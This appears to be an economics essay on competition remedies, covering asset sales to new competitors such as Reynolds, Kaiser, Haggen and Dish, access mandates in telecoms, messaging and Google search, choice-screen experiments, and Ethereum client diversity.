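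Breaking up a firm and imposing rules on its conduct both require long supervision, so that burden is not a reason to prefer either remedy. A court spent twelve years supervising AT&T's breakup, but the rules for Google will also need years of oversight, and every one of them requires the company to help its competitors. Montoya criticises Brinkema for giving little weight to evidence that Google had invented new ways to favour itself each time it gave up an old one.

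Network effects are a sounder reason for judges to be cautious. Kwoka and Valletti, who generally favour breakups, warn that if a court split a platform into similar pieces, users would probably gather on one of them again. Selling AdX would have avoided this problem by separating two stages of the business and leaving each whole. The sale would still have needed rules to stop the new owner from favouring some customers over others.

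American antitrust agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. One case was against Meta and two were against Google, over its advertising technology and its search engine. Monopolisation trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

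## Selling assets to create a new competitor

Courts seldom break up an existing monopoly, but competition agencies often make companies sell assets before allowing a merger. If two supermarket chains with shops in the same town want to merge, an agency can approve the deal on condition that they sell one chain's shops there to somebody else, so that the town keeps as many competing owners as before. Governments have also sold their own factories to firms that might challenge a dominant producer.

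Merging companies usually propose what to sell and to whom, and the agency checks the buyer's finances and plans. It may require the companies to have a buyer before the merger closes, because the assets can lose staff and customers if the search continues afterward.

The merging companies have a reason to propose a weak buyer. Suppose a strong buyer would pay $100 million for a factory and a weak one $80 million, but the merged company would earn $10 million a year less if it competed against the strong one. Selling to the weak buyer would make up for the lower price in two years and leave the company better off after that.

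The package can be a whole business, with its managers, suppliers, computer systems and customers, or selected assets, such as two factories or the rights to one product. The merging companies give up less if they sell only selected assets, but the buyer then has to supply whatever is missing. An experienced buyer can do that more easily, but if it already competes in the same market, the sale makes it larger without replacing the competitor that the merger removed. A newcomer replaces that competitor but has to learn the business.

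Most buyers also need the seller's help at first, for example with ingredients, billing or access to a network. The buyer may be unable to serve its customers if this help ends too soon, but if it goes on for years, the seller influences its rival's costs and learns about its plans.

### The FTC's study of its own remedies

*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) examined 89 of the agency's merger orders. For 50 of them, officials interviewed buyers, sellers and other companies in the market and collected sales figures. They called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years, and a qualified success if it took longer. They rated more than 80 percent of the 50 orders a success or qualified success.

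When competitors had not yet completed their merger, every sale of a whole business succeeded, and about 70 percent of sales of selected assets did. Buyers of selected assets complained of gaps in the package, too little time to inspect it, and trouble taking over functions such as accounting and ordering.

The gap is large, but the FTC did not choose the packages at random. It generally accepted selected assets only where it thought a buyer could manage with them, so the 30 percent failure rate comes from cases that officials had considered suitable. The FTC was also evaluating its own decisions, and it relied on questionnaires sent to the buyers, rather than the full test, for supermarkets, pharmacies, funeral homes and clinics.

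### Reynolds and Kaiser

Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium from 1909 until 1941. In the late 1930s, its output and imports made up about 90 percent of the country's supply. During the Second World War, the government spent $620 million on aluminium plants, according to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox, 1950), a ruling on whether to break up the company. In 1945, an appeals court found that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, but it postponed any remedy until the government had disposed of these plants. Congress had told officials to sell them in a way that encouraged competition.

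The government had only two suitable plants for refining ore into alumina, the powder from which smelters make aluminium. It could therefore create at most two companies that controlled every main stage of production, as Alcoa did. Crandall reports that officials approached more than 200 firms and that only two, Reynolds and Kaiser, were willing to take on the expense. Reynolds made aluminium foil and had opened its own smelters in 1941 with a government loan. Kaiser, an industrial group known for building ships, was new to aluminium.

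Alcoa's patents nearly stopped the programme. One of the alumina plants used an Alcoa process for low-grade ore. Time reported that Alcoa's refusal to license the process had blocked the lease to Reynolds. Alcoa then agreed to let both firms use its alumina patents royalty-free, provided they shared any improvements with it. Judge Knox removed that condition in 1950.

The financial terms were generous. The firms leased most of their plants from 1946 and bought them in 1949, paying 5 percent at once and the rest over 25 years at 4 percent interest. They could pay the debt in aluminium, which gave them an outlet when sales were slow. Kaiser paid $36 million for three plants that had cost $90 million to build, according to Time. Knox estimated that the two firms paid about $73 million less than the plants they bought in 1949 were worth.

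Crandall gives each company's share of American smelting capacity:

| | 1949 | 1955 | 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa (percent) | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Reynolds (percent) | 35 | 27 | 27 |
| Kaiser (percent) | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| Others (percent) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Effective number of suppliers | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Total capacity (thousand tons) | 654 | 1,635 | 2,194 |

Kaiser at first depended on Alcoa for ore, buying 92 percent of its supply from the company between 1946 and 1949. In 1949, it spent about 10 percent more than Alcoa to produce a pound of metal. The ore contract ran until 1963, but Kaiser could cancel purchases in stages as it opened its own mines. It developed ore deposits in Jamaica in the early 1950s.

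The government kept helping after it sold the plants. When the Korean War began, it wanted more aluminium and offered to buy up to five years' output from new smelters if the owners could not use or sell it. According to *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (Cashin 1957), the owners could also deduct most of the construction cost from their taxable income within five years, and the government guaranteed $76.75 million of Reynolds's loans. Alcoa received purchase contracts and tax relief too. Anaconda, Harvey and Ormet entered the market with some of this support.

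Reynolds and Kaiser both survived as competitors for decades. *Mergers and acquisitions* (2024), a chapter in a history of the aluminium business, lists them among the six companies that led the world industry for 30 years after the war. Alcoa bought Reynolds in 2000, and Kaiser gave up smelting after going bankrupt in 2002.

It is harder to tell whether customers paid less. The chapter describes the six as an oligopoly that influenced prices by adjusting stocks and output, and kept spare capacity that discouraged newcomers. Crandall analysed real aluminium prices from 1926 to 1950, allowing for the cost of electricity and other influences, and found no detectable change after 1945. But 25 years of data are too few to settle the question, and one of his estimates is a fall of about 7 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of nearly a fifth.

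Crandall also argues that new firms would probably have entered without help, because American output grew from 146,000 tons in 1937 to more than 1.25 million during the Korean War. That may be right for the 1950s, but it is less convincing for 1945, when almost every firm that officials approached turned down modern plants at a discount. Knox noted that the post-war industry had grown with hardly any outside private investment except a Kaiser share issue that raised about $8 million. The plant sales probably gave the United States two strong producers several years earlier than the market would have.

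### Haggen

In 2015, the supermarket chain Albertsons bought its rival Safeway for $9.2 billion. To settle the FTC's objections, the companies agreed to sell 168 supermarkets in 130 local markets (FTC, *In the Matter of Cerberus Institutional Partners V, LP*). Haggen, a small chain in the Pacific Northwest, took 146 of them. The FTC (2015) said the settlement would ensure that shoppers continued to benefit from competition.

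Haggen had 18 shops and 2,000 employees before it bought 146 shops from Albertson's and Safeway. The purchase increased its size to 164 shops and more than 10,000 employees, and took it into California, Nevada and Arizona, according to Chain Store Age's *Albertson's and Safeway to sell 146 stores to Haggen* (2014). The new shops were working businesses, but Haggen did not get the whole organisation that had supplied and advertised them. It had to change the signs, prices and computer systems in all of them within a few months, in places where few people had heard of it.

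Haggen was bankrupt by September 2015. It sued Albertsons for more than $1 billion, alleging that Albertsons had supplied misleading price data and disrupted the handover. Albertsons denied the claims and later settled for $5.75 million, so no court decided how much of the failure was Haggen's own fault.

That November, a bankruptcy judge let Albertsons buy back 33 of the shops. Haggen had paid more than $300 million for all 146, or about $2 million each. Albertsons paid about $14 million, or roughly $420,000 each, according to Value Network Issues' *Albertsons to Buy Back 33 Stores It Sold as Part of Merger With Safeway* (2015). The prices are only roughly comparable because Albertsons was buying closed shops that it would have to reopen. PYMNTS reports that the FTC did not object to the sale because nobody else had bid for the shops. In 2016, according to Northwest News Network, Albertsons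 also bought the profitable core of Haggen, the company that was supposed to compete with it.

This experience made a similar plan harder to defend when the supermarket chain Kroger tried to buy Albertsons. Kroger offered to sell 579 shops to C&S, a wholesaler that ran only 23 supermarkets. A federal judge blocked the merger in December 2024, partly because she doubted that C&S could use the assets it would receive to compete successfully.

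### Dish

In 2019, T-Mobile and Sprint, the third and fourth largest American mobile networks, wanted to merge. The Department of Justice agreed on condition that Dish, a satellite television company, became the new fourth network. Dish owned licences for large amounts of radio spectrum but had no mobile network. Several states sued to stop the merger, but a judge ruled against them in 2020, relying partly on Dish's plans.

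Dish agreed to pay about $5 billion for some spectrum and Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand, according to The Daily Upside's *AT&T Strikes $23B Deal for EchoStar 5G Spectrum Licenses*. The prepaid business cost $1.4 billion and had about 9 million of Sprint's roughly 54 million customers. Dish never bought the spectrum. T-Mobile had to let Dish's customers use its network for seven years and offer Dish at least 20,000 of its antenna sites. To keep its existing licences, Dish promised the FCC that its own 5G network would be available to 70 percent of Americans by June 2023, and agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion if it missed that target.

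Dish expected the network to cost about $10 billion. Dish met the 2023 target, and by 2024 the network reached roughly 80 percent of the population. But its promise to the FCC was about coverage and included no target for customer numbers. By the end of 2024, Boost had only about 7 million customers, many of whom still used other companies' networks. Dish had to pay both for its own network and to use T-Mobile's. In 2022, sooner than Dish had expected, T-Mobile switched off an older Sprint network that many Boost phones needed.

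In 2025, the FCC began examining whether EchoStar, which by then owned Dish, was using its spectrum enough. The Desk (2025) reports that the agency threatened to revoke licences, and that SpaceX, which wanted spectrum for its satellites, also pressed for a change. EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, said the company had met every construction deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Paying $23 Billion for EchoStar Wireless Licenses*. Meeting the deadlines did not answer the FCC's complaint that the spectrum was underused.

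That August, EchoStar (2025) announced it would sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion. Boost would keep the central computer system that manages its service but rely on AT&T's antennas. In September, EchoStar agreed to sell more spectrum to SpaceX. PhoneArena's *SpaceX gets the spectrum it wanted in a $17 billion deal with Echostar* gives the price as $17 billion, while IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge significance of EchoStar's AWS-4 spectrum sale to SpaceX* (2025) puts it at about $19 billion, including interest SpaceX agreed to pay on EchoStar's debts. According to the blog, the deal marks Dish's exit as a network provider and leaves three national networks.

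EchoStar's shares rose 17 percent on the day of the SpaceX deal. Its licences were worth far more to other companies than its struggling mobile business was worth to anyone, so its owners could profit even though the plan for a fourth network had failed. An agency that chooses a buyer with valuable assets needs to consider what the buyer would gain by selling them.

### Signs that a bought competitor is failing

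The buyer of the assets should depend less on larger rivals each year. Kaiser became less dependent once it had its own ore, but Boost went from relying on T-Mobile to relying on AT&T. An agency can track the share of the buyer's inputs that competitors still supply, or of its network traffic that they still carry, and ask the buyer for a date when it expects to manage without them.

Sales and customer numbers usually give an earlier warning than checks on whether the buyer is meeting its settlement obligations, because it may meet them while losing customers. Shop closures and requests to change the terms of the sale come later. For example, Albertsons had promised to limit its hiring of staff from the shops it sold to Haggen, to protect Haggen's workforce. Once Haggen announced closures, the promise made it harder for those workers to find jobs, and the FTC approved a change to it.

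A company can survive a serious cash shortage. Between October 1946 and June 1947, Reynolds's cash fell from $17.2 million to $6.6 million. The company shut a smelter and sold about half its stake in another company for $12 million, then missed part of the recovery because it had too little metal to sell. Reynolds survived because demand returned and it still had something to sell. Haggen had little time to recover because it was losing money in so many new places at once.

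Agencies have to look for these signs themselves. The FTC's 2017 study found that buyers did not always report problems to officials, even when the seller was causing them. An agency also needs some way to act on what it finds. Judge Knox refused to break up Alcoa in 1950, but he gave the government five years to return to court if Reynolds and Kaiser could not compete. By contrast, the FTC had no replacement buyer ready when Haggen failed.

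## Forcing a dominant firm to give rivals access

Dish could sell mobile service before it had its own network because T-Mobile had to carry Dish's customers. An access mandate places a similar duty on a dominant firm without requiring a merger first. The firm stays whole and its customers notice little, but it has to keep supplying rivals it would rather not have.

### The terms of access

A regulator opening a telephone network to rivals must first decide how much of it to open. A rival might resell the owner's complete service under its own name, or rent a line together with the owner's switching equipment. It might also rent only the copper wire and attach its own equipment at the exchange, or rent space in the underground ducts and pull its own cable through. A reseller can start within weeks but cannot offer a faster connection than the owner does, while a firm that rents ducts must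 spend far more but can offer any speed its cable will carry.

The regulator also decides who may apply for access. If any firm can, the main beneficiary may be another very large firm. Conditions on applicants' finances or security keep out firms that would misuse the access, but they may also keep out the newcomers the access was meant to help.

A rental price can be based on the owner's retail price, minus the costs the owner saves by not serving the customer itself. It can also be based on the cost of the network, or be zero. The gap between the rental and retail prices matters as much as the rental price. If the gap is too small to cover a rival's other costs, the rival faces what economists call a margin squeeze. For example, if the owner sells telephone service for $30 a month and charges rivals $20 for the line, a rival that spends $12 a month per customer on equipment and customer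 service loses $2 on each customer, however well it is run.

The technical terms of access can make a fair price worthless. The owner might connect its own customers in three days and a rival's in thirty, or change an interface without warning. A common standard written by an outside body prevents some of this but can take years to agree on, whereas the owner's existing interface is available immediately. The length of the mandate matters too, because a rival is unlikely to buy equipment that lasts ten years if its right to access ends after two.

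### Why cheap access can discourage building

Suppose that running a new line past a home costs $600, whether or not the household subscribes. If one household in five does, the cost is $3,000 per customer. Investors who need 15 percent a year must then earn $450 a year from each customer, or $37.50 a month. In general, if K is the cost of passing a home, s the share of homes that subscribe and r the annual return investors need, the monthly cost per customer is

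rK/(12s).

If a rival can rent a line for $15 a month, building its own is cheaper only if it serves more than half of all homes. At $25 a month, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

Renting the dominant firm's network can help a newcomer build its own later, because the newcomer can win 30 percent of a town's customers before digging up any streets. But the lower the rent, the larger the share it needs before building makes sense. The economist Martin Cave proposed a "ladder of investment", in which regulators make access cheap at first and then raise the price so that entrants build more of the network themselves. This requires a regulator to raise costs for the small firms it has just helped to create, and their customers will complain.

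Low rents can also discourage the owner from building. Suppose that a new fibre line costs $25 a month to provide and is equally likely to be worth $45 or $10 a month to customers. The average is $27.50, so the owner builds it. If rivals may rent successful lines for $25, competition pulls the revenue from those lines down to about $25, while the owner still bears the whole loss on the others. Its average revenue falls to about $17.50, so it does not build.

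### Renting telephone lines in America

The 1984 breakup of AT&T left local telephone service close to a monopoly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to end that by letting newcomers connect their own networks to the existing ones, rent parts of those networks, or buy complete service at a discount and resell it. The FCC told state regulators to base rents on what an efficient network would cost with current technology. The local companies objected that these rents were less than they had actually spent.

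Investors financed some 300 new companies. Three of them, NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, rented copper lines and added their own equipment to sell fast internet service. All three went bankrupt in 2001. AT&T bought NorthPoint's equipment but not its business, and about 100,000 customers lost their connections. Covad survived by shedding about $1.4 billion of debt. The access rules were only part of the reason they failed. The companies complained that the local monopolies delivered lines slowly and badly, but they had also borrowed heavily to expand across the country, and lenders withdrew from the whole industry in 2000.

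Even so, the number of lines that newcomers served kept rising, from about 8 million at the end of 1999 (4 percent of the total) to about 33 million at the end of 2004 (18 percent), according to the FCC. But newcomers rented around half of these from the local monopolies as complete packages of line and switching, and only about a quarter ran over the newcomers' own wires. AT&T and MCI, the biggest users of the package, could sell the monopolies' service under their own well-known names.

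A federal appeals court struck down the rules behind the package in March 2004, and the FCC ended rivals' right to rent it the following year. AT&T stopped seeking new household customers within months of the ruling. AT&T and MCI then agreed to sell themselves to the regional companies whose lines they had been renting. By the end of 2006, newcomers served fewer than 30 million lines.

Cable television companies lasted much longer as telephone rivals. They already had wires into most homes, so they needed only the right to exchange calls with the telephone companies and to let new customers keep their old numbers, and the 1996 Act gave them both. By the end of 2010, about 32 million American telephone lines ran over the internet, and cable companies supplied most of them. The duty to connect calls therefore did more for lasting competition than the duty to rent out whole networks, but only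 because cable companies already had their own wires.

*Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?* (Crandall, Ingraham and Singer, 2004) found that newcomers' own lines grew faster, relative to the lines they rented, in states where rents were higher. This fits the argument that low rents discourage building. But high rents also reduce the number of rented lines, which would raise the ratio of owned to rented lines even if newcomers built nothing extra.

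### Renting telephone lines in Europe

European Union law made former telephone monopolies rent out their copper lines from January 2001. The French regulator cut the monthly rent to €10.50 in 2002, and an internet provider called Free began selling broadband for €29.99. Competitors rented about 1.6 million lines in France by the end of 2004 and more than 6 million four years later.

Progress in Britain was slow until BT, the former monopoly, agreed in September 2005 to run its local network as a separate division, Openreach. Openreach had to serve rivals on the same terms as BT's own retail business. The number of lines rented by rivals rose from under 200,000 that autumn to more than 5 million in 2008. Separation was not the only cause, since rents and technology also changed over those years, but it addressed BT's incentive to give rivals poor service.

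Free became a lasting rival. It began laying fibre in 2006, opened a mobile network in 2012 and is still one of France's four national operators. It still depends partly on access, since much of its fibre runs through ducts owned by Orange, the former monopoly, and operators share the final stretch into many buildings. In Britain, Sky and TalkTalk also won millions of broadband customers, but neither built a national network of lines to homes, and TalkTalk sold its fibre-building business in 2020 for about £200 million. They gave customers a real choice of seller, but for most of that time a fault or price rise at Openreach affected them both.

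Statistical studies give little support to the ladder idea. *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures* (Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin, 2014) covered 15 European countries from 2002 to 2010. It found weak evidence that entrants moved from buying wholesale broadband to renting bare copper, and no evidence that they moved from copper to building their own new lines. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) covered more than 70 operators in 20 countries and found that stronger access rules reduced investment. It also found that regulators imposed more access after incumbents had invested, which would give incumbents good reason to invest less.

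Customers also got better service. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), a study of British telephone exchanges, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven found that rivals renting bare copper lines increased the number of broadband subscribers only in the early years, but kept improving service quality after that. These rivals had their own equipment in the exchange, so they could offer faster connections than BT. American rivals could not do this with the packages they rented. Europe's rules also stayed in place long enough for the equipment to pay for itself, while American companies spent eight years in court over which parts of the network they could rent.

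### AT&T's patents after 1956

Any number of firms can use an invention at once, so rivals given access to a company's patents don't have to wait for it to connect a line. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) shows how much difference opening patents made in one large case, and where it had no effect.

In 1949, the American government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T, and the case ended in January 1956 with a much milder decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all its existing patents free of charge. It had typically charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, including patents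 from Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use, so Watzinger and colleagues counted citations. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 others of the same age, in the same field and with the same number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955, when news of the likely terms was spreading, other companies cited the Bell patents more. Over the next six years, each Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected from the comparison group. Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by 6 percent.

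General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had licences, and the decree's free terms did not apply to them. These companies and a fourth with its own patent agreement did not cite Bell patents more than before, so it is unlikely that others cited them more simply because Bell's technology had become more fashionable. AT&T built a little less on its own patents, but the increase elsewhere was larger.

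About 42 percent of the patents mainly concerned telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, but almost none of the extra citations came from that field. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's designs but had hardly anyone to sell to. A witness told Congress that being able to manufacture under a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market. In electronics and measuring instruments, where AT&T did not control the customers, small firms could sell what they invented. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the independent semiconductor industry.

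The decree therefore helped American invention but did not remedy AT&T's monopoly, and the government sued again in 1974 over much the same conduct. Citations measure only patented ideas, and patent examiners add some of the citations. But the contrast between fields is hard to explain without AT&T's control of its own purchasing.

### Sending messages between rival apps

WhatsApp users have long been able to message only other WhatsApp users. Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act is meant to change that for the largest messaging services, which so far means WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, any provider operating or planning to operate in the Union may request a free connection, and Meta must meet a reasonable request within three months. The duty covered messages and files between two people from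 2024 and group chats from September 2025. It will extend to voice and video calls in September 2027.

Connecting the apps is harder than connecting telephones because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Meta publishes the technical conditions, and other apps have to use the same encryption method as WhatsApp or prove that theirs is as secure. Suppose Anna uses an app called BirdyChat and Ben uses WhatsApp. Once Ben has switched on outside chats, Anna's app connects to WhatsApp's server and presents a digitally signed statement from BirdyChat that the account is hers. The two phones then exchange public keys, which anyone may see, and each keeps its private key secret.

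A toy example shows how this protects the message. Anna's private key is 6 and Ben's is 7. Each phone raises 3 to the power of its private key, divides the result by 17 and publishes the remainder, which is 15 for Anna and 11 for Ben. Anna's phone then raises Ben's 11 to the power 6, and Ben's raises Anna's 15 to the power 7. Both results leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 17, so the phones share a secret number that neither has sent. Real systems do something similar with numbers too large to guess, and change the secret as the conversation goes on. Anna's phone scrambles the message with the secret, WhatsApp's server delivers it, and Ben's phone unscrambles it. WhatsApp can tell who is writing to whom, but can't read what they write.

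Encryption cannot control what BirdyChat does with a message once Anna's phone has unscrambled it. Anna and Ben also have to trust each other's service to supply the right public key, since a false one would let somebody else read their messages. Meta says in *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) that it has kept end-to-end encryption "as far as possible". Signal and Threema, two established apps that compete on privacy, refused to connect because they thought doing so would weaken their users' protection.

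Only two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, had connected to WhatsApp by April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Both launched in November 2025. The Commission considers it too early to judge the rule, and expects the connection to become more attractive once it includes calls. But it may still attract few rivals. Apps are free and most people can install several, so a small app gains less from compatibility than a small telephone company did. Chats with other apps are also off by default in WhatsApp, according to Galaxus's review *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, so a BirdyChat user may have to ask each friend to change a setting.

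Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) suggests requiring every relevant messaging service to connect, not only the largest. Small providers would no longer need to volunteer, but the rule would impose costs on the firms that the law is supposed to help. The Commission also considered extending the duty to social networks. Its April 2026 study, summarised in WIK's *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market*, found this technically feasible but warned that it might further entrench the dominant networks. The Commission decided against it for now, citing mixed evidence of demand. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the Commission is using complexity as an excuse, while users still have to choose between a network they prefer and the one their friends are on.

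### Google's search data

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally protected its monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government asked him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. He refused in September 2025, saying that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts and that a sale would be risky. He also thought that AI chatbots had begun to compete seriously with Google.

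Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share data. Search engines use data on what people click to improve their rankings. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up, so the engine with the most users has the most data to improve with. Google must give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some records of what users searched for and clicked, but not its advertising data. For a time, it must also let them show its search results to their own users, for up to 40 percent of their queries at first and a smaller share later. This works like Cave's ladder, because rivals have to replace Google's results with their own as the limit falls. The order lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

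Google may still pay Apple and others to make it the default, provided the deals are not exclusive and come up for renewal every year. Judge Mehta feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them, including small browser makers. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Sandeep Vaheesan (2026), whose organisation supported the government in court, objects that the judges in both of Google's monopoly cases let the company keep its most powerful weapons. He accepts that Google first won the market with a better product.

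The two sides spent much of 2026 arguing over details. A technical committee helps to settle who qualifies, how often Google must supply fresh data and the terms of the licences. In May, the Department of Justice told the court that the remedy depended on rivals being able to speak to the committee safely. The two sides disagreed over whether Google's outside lawyers could see an applicant's plans to invest and compete. Rivals may not apply if they think Google will learn those plans, but Google can't easily challenge an unsuitable applicant without some information. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google has also told the court that officials are demanding more than the order requires.

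That same month, Mehta refused to suspend data sharing during Google's appeal, partly because he expected any transfers to be delayed anyway (Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026)). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government and the states want stronger remedies, and the states have asked the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

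Europe has had a similar rule in force since March 2024, with poor results. Google offers rival search engines a licence to a dataset of searches and clicks, but the European Commission found "no meaningful uptake". DuckDuckGo, a smaller, privacy-focused search engine, complained in 2024 that Google had removed about 99 percent of distinct queries to protect users' identities. Small engines most need help with rare queries, which are also the most likely to identify somebody. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share, with a deadline of 27 July for binding measures.

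### Choice screens and a field experiment

A rival with better data still has to persuade people to try it. Since 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Google and Apple to show users a choice screen, which lists competing browsers or search engines and asks them to pick one. The Commission reports that the browser Aloha gained new users 250 percent faster and that Firefox's daily users doubled on iPhones in Germany and France. These figures come from the companies themselves and are weak evidence about the market as a whole. A small browser can double its share from 1 percent of users to 2 percent, for example, while barely reducing the leader's share.

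Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied why so few people leave Google. They recruited 2,354 Americans who searched the web on desktop computers and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, so switching took almost no effort. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in that group switched to Microsoft's Bing.

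Researchers offered another group of Google users money to use Bing for two weeks. When the offer was $10, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept using Bing after the payments ended. That is about 19 in every 100 people offered $10, compared with about one in 100 who switched when they were only asked to choose. Two thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many people seem to prefer Google partly because they have never used anything else.

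A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Of those who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. Among those who kept it, some had come to like it, but 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate several remedies in the American desktop market:

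| Remedy | Predicted effect on market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when Chrome is first installed | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points | Small benefit |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | Very little change | Very little change |

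The prediction about data sharing is directly relevant to Mehta's order. The economists used Bing's internal records to estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that users click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of the work speculative. Bing already has a lot of data, and a search engine that starts with far less should gain more from Google's records, because the economists estimate that each doubling of data brings roughly the same improvement.

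The experiment left out phones, where changing the default may be harder, and the volunteers were better educated and richer than the average American. Microsoft supplied data, three of the five economists had worked at its research arm, and one had consulted for Google. But the main result agrees with work by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, who found that Europe's choice screen had only a small effect on search. Choice screens can do more where people already know the alternative. After Russia's competition authority made Google offer one in 2017, the domestic search engine Yandex's share of searches on Android phones rose from under 40 percent to more than half within about two years. The same settlement also ended Google's exclusive deals with phone makers, so the choice screen does not explain the whole increase.

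### Access that exists only on paper

Regulators can easily count published offers and signed licences, but a mandate may still fail later, because a rival has to apply, receive access that works, win customers and keep them. The Commission's 2026 review contains figures for some of these stages. Between May and December 2025, developers sent Apple 102 requests to connect with features of its phones and tablets, and its annual report lists solutions for 22 requests. Google had received 57 public requests for Android by March 2026 and had released no solution for any of them. These figures do not prove obstruction, since some requests may have been unreasonable, but they show that a right to request access does not guarantee getting it.

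Even when a dominant firm must give rivals access, small design details can determine whether customers reach them. Since 2024, Apple has had to let Europeans install app stores other than its own. Epic Games, which runs one, found that 65 percent of people who began installing it gave up partway through Apple's screens and warnings. After Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, under pressure from a European Commission investigation, that share fell to 25 percent, although the legal right to install other stores had not changed.

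Someone also has to keep checking that the dominant firm complies. In 2009, Microsoft promised that for five years it would show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. A 2011 software update omitted the screen, and about 15 million people did not see it over the following 14 months. The European Commission, which had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

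## Persuading users to spread out: Ethereum's software

Ethereum is a public ledger, kept on thousands of computers at once, that records payments in a currency called ether and runs small programs called smart contracts. Each of these computers runs a client, a program that follows Ethereum's published rules. Different teams write free clients in different programming languages, so a bug in one need not affect the others. Users have nevertheless crowded onto a single client several times. No regulator or large buyer can order them to switch, but other members of the community have tried to persuade them to.

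Each computer needs two clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client keeps the computers in agreement about which block of transactions comes next. Geth, Nethermind, Reth and Besu are the main execution clients. Lighthouse, Prysm, Teku and Nimbus are the main consensus clients.

Validators are participants who deposit ether and vote on which blocks are valid. Each vote counts in proportion to the validator's deposit, or stake. At the end of September 2026 validators had staked 43.8 million ether, 35.9 percent of all ether, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A block becomes irreversible, or reaches finality, once validators holding two thirds of the staked ether have voted for it.

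### Why one third and two thirds are dangerous shares

Validators can finalise blocks only if those still working hold at least two thirds of the stake. If a client crashes and the validators using it hold more than one third, finality stops. New blocks still appear, but nobody can be sure that the payments in them will stand.

It is worse if X keeps running but accepts an invalid block, such as one that creates ether from nothing. X's users then build on that block while everyone else rejects it. If s is at least two thirds, X's users can finalise the invalid chain without anyone else's votes. *Diversity*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's Ethereum guide eth2book, estimates that this could take as little as 13 minutes. The same limits apply to execution clients, because a consensus client relies on its execution client to check the transactions in a block.

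If X has between one third and two thirds of the stake, neither chain can finalise at first. Ethereum breaks the deadlock with a penalty called the inactivity leak, which drains the stake of absent validators until those present hold two thirds of what is left. It starts once more than four epochs, of 6.4 minutes each, have passed without finality. By the formula in eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, a validator that stays offline for t epochs keeps roughly this fraction of its stake:

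e^(−t²/2²⁵)

A validator with 32 ether loses about 0.05 ether in the first day, but 2.3 within a week and 8.2 within two weeks. After about three weeks its balance falls below 16.75 ether and it has to leave. Ethereum's *Bellatrix*, a 2022 version of the rules, set the rate of these losses, and *Electra*, the 2025 version, did not change it.

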